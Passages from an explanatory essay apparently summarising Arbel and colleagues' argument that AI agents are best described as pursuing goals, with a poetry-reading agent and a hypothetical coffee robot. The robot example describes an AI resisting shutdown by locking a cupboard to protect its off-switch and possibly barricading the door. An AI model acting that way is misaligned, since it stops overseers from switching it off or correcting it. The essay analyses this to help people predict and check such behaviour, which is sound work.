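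To make models better at reasoning, developers train them on mathematical and programming problems with checkable answers. Arbel and colleagues think that capability and values "do not cleanly separate" in this training, because a model that has practised reaching objectives seems to become inclined to pursue them, as well as able to. They offer this as an interpretation and don't test it. If they are right, developers who try only to improve a planner may also change how persistently it pursues whatever goal it has.

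### What we lose by avoiding the words

Arbel and colleagues worry more about people who refuse to speak of goals at all. Someone who calls an AI agent "just software" is correct, but she may fail to foresee what it will do. Their example is an agent organising a poetry reading. It chooses a venue, decides whom to invite and deals with scheduling clashes without a human making those decisions. If a tool doesn't work, it looks for another way. They argue that saying the agent decided is the simplest description, and that treating such systems as mere software is less useful for making policy.

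Suppose the coffee robot locks the cupboard on Monday, and an engineer removes the lock on Tuesday. If she has recorded only that the robot locks cupboards, she will think she has solved the problem. But if she describes it as acting to complete the delivery, she will expect it to try to protect the switch another way, such as by pushing a table against the door, and she can check for that before anyone relies on the repair.

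The same description helps her predict when the behaviour should stop. If she says the robot stays on when this makes the coffee more likely to arrive, she will expect to be able to switch it off once the cup is on the table. Saying that it wants to live would lead her to expect a struggle whenever she reaches for the switch.
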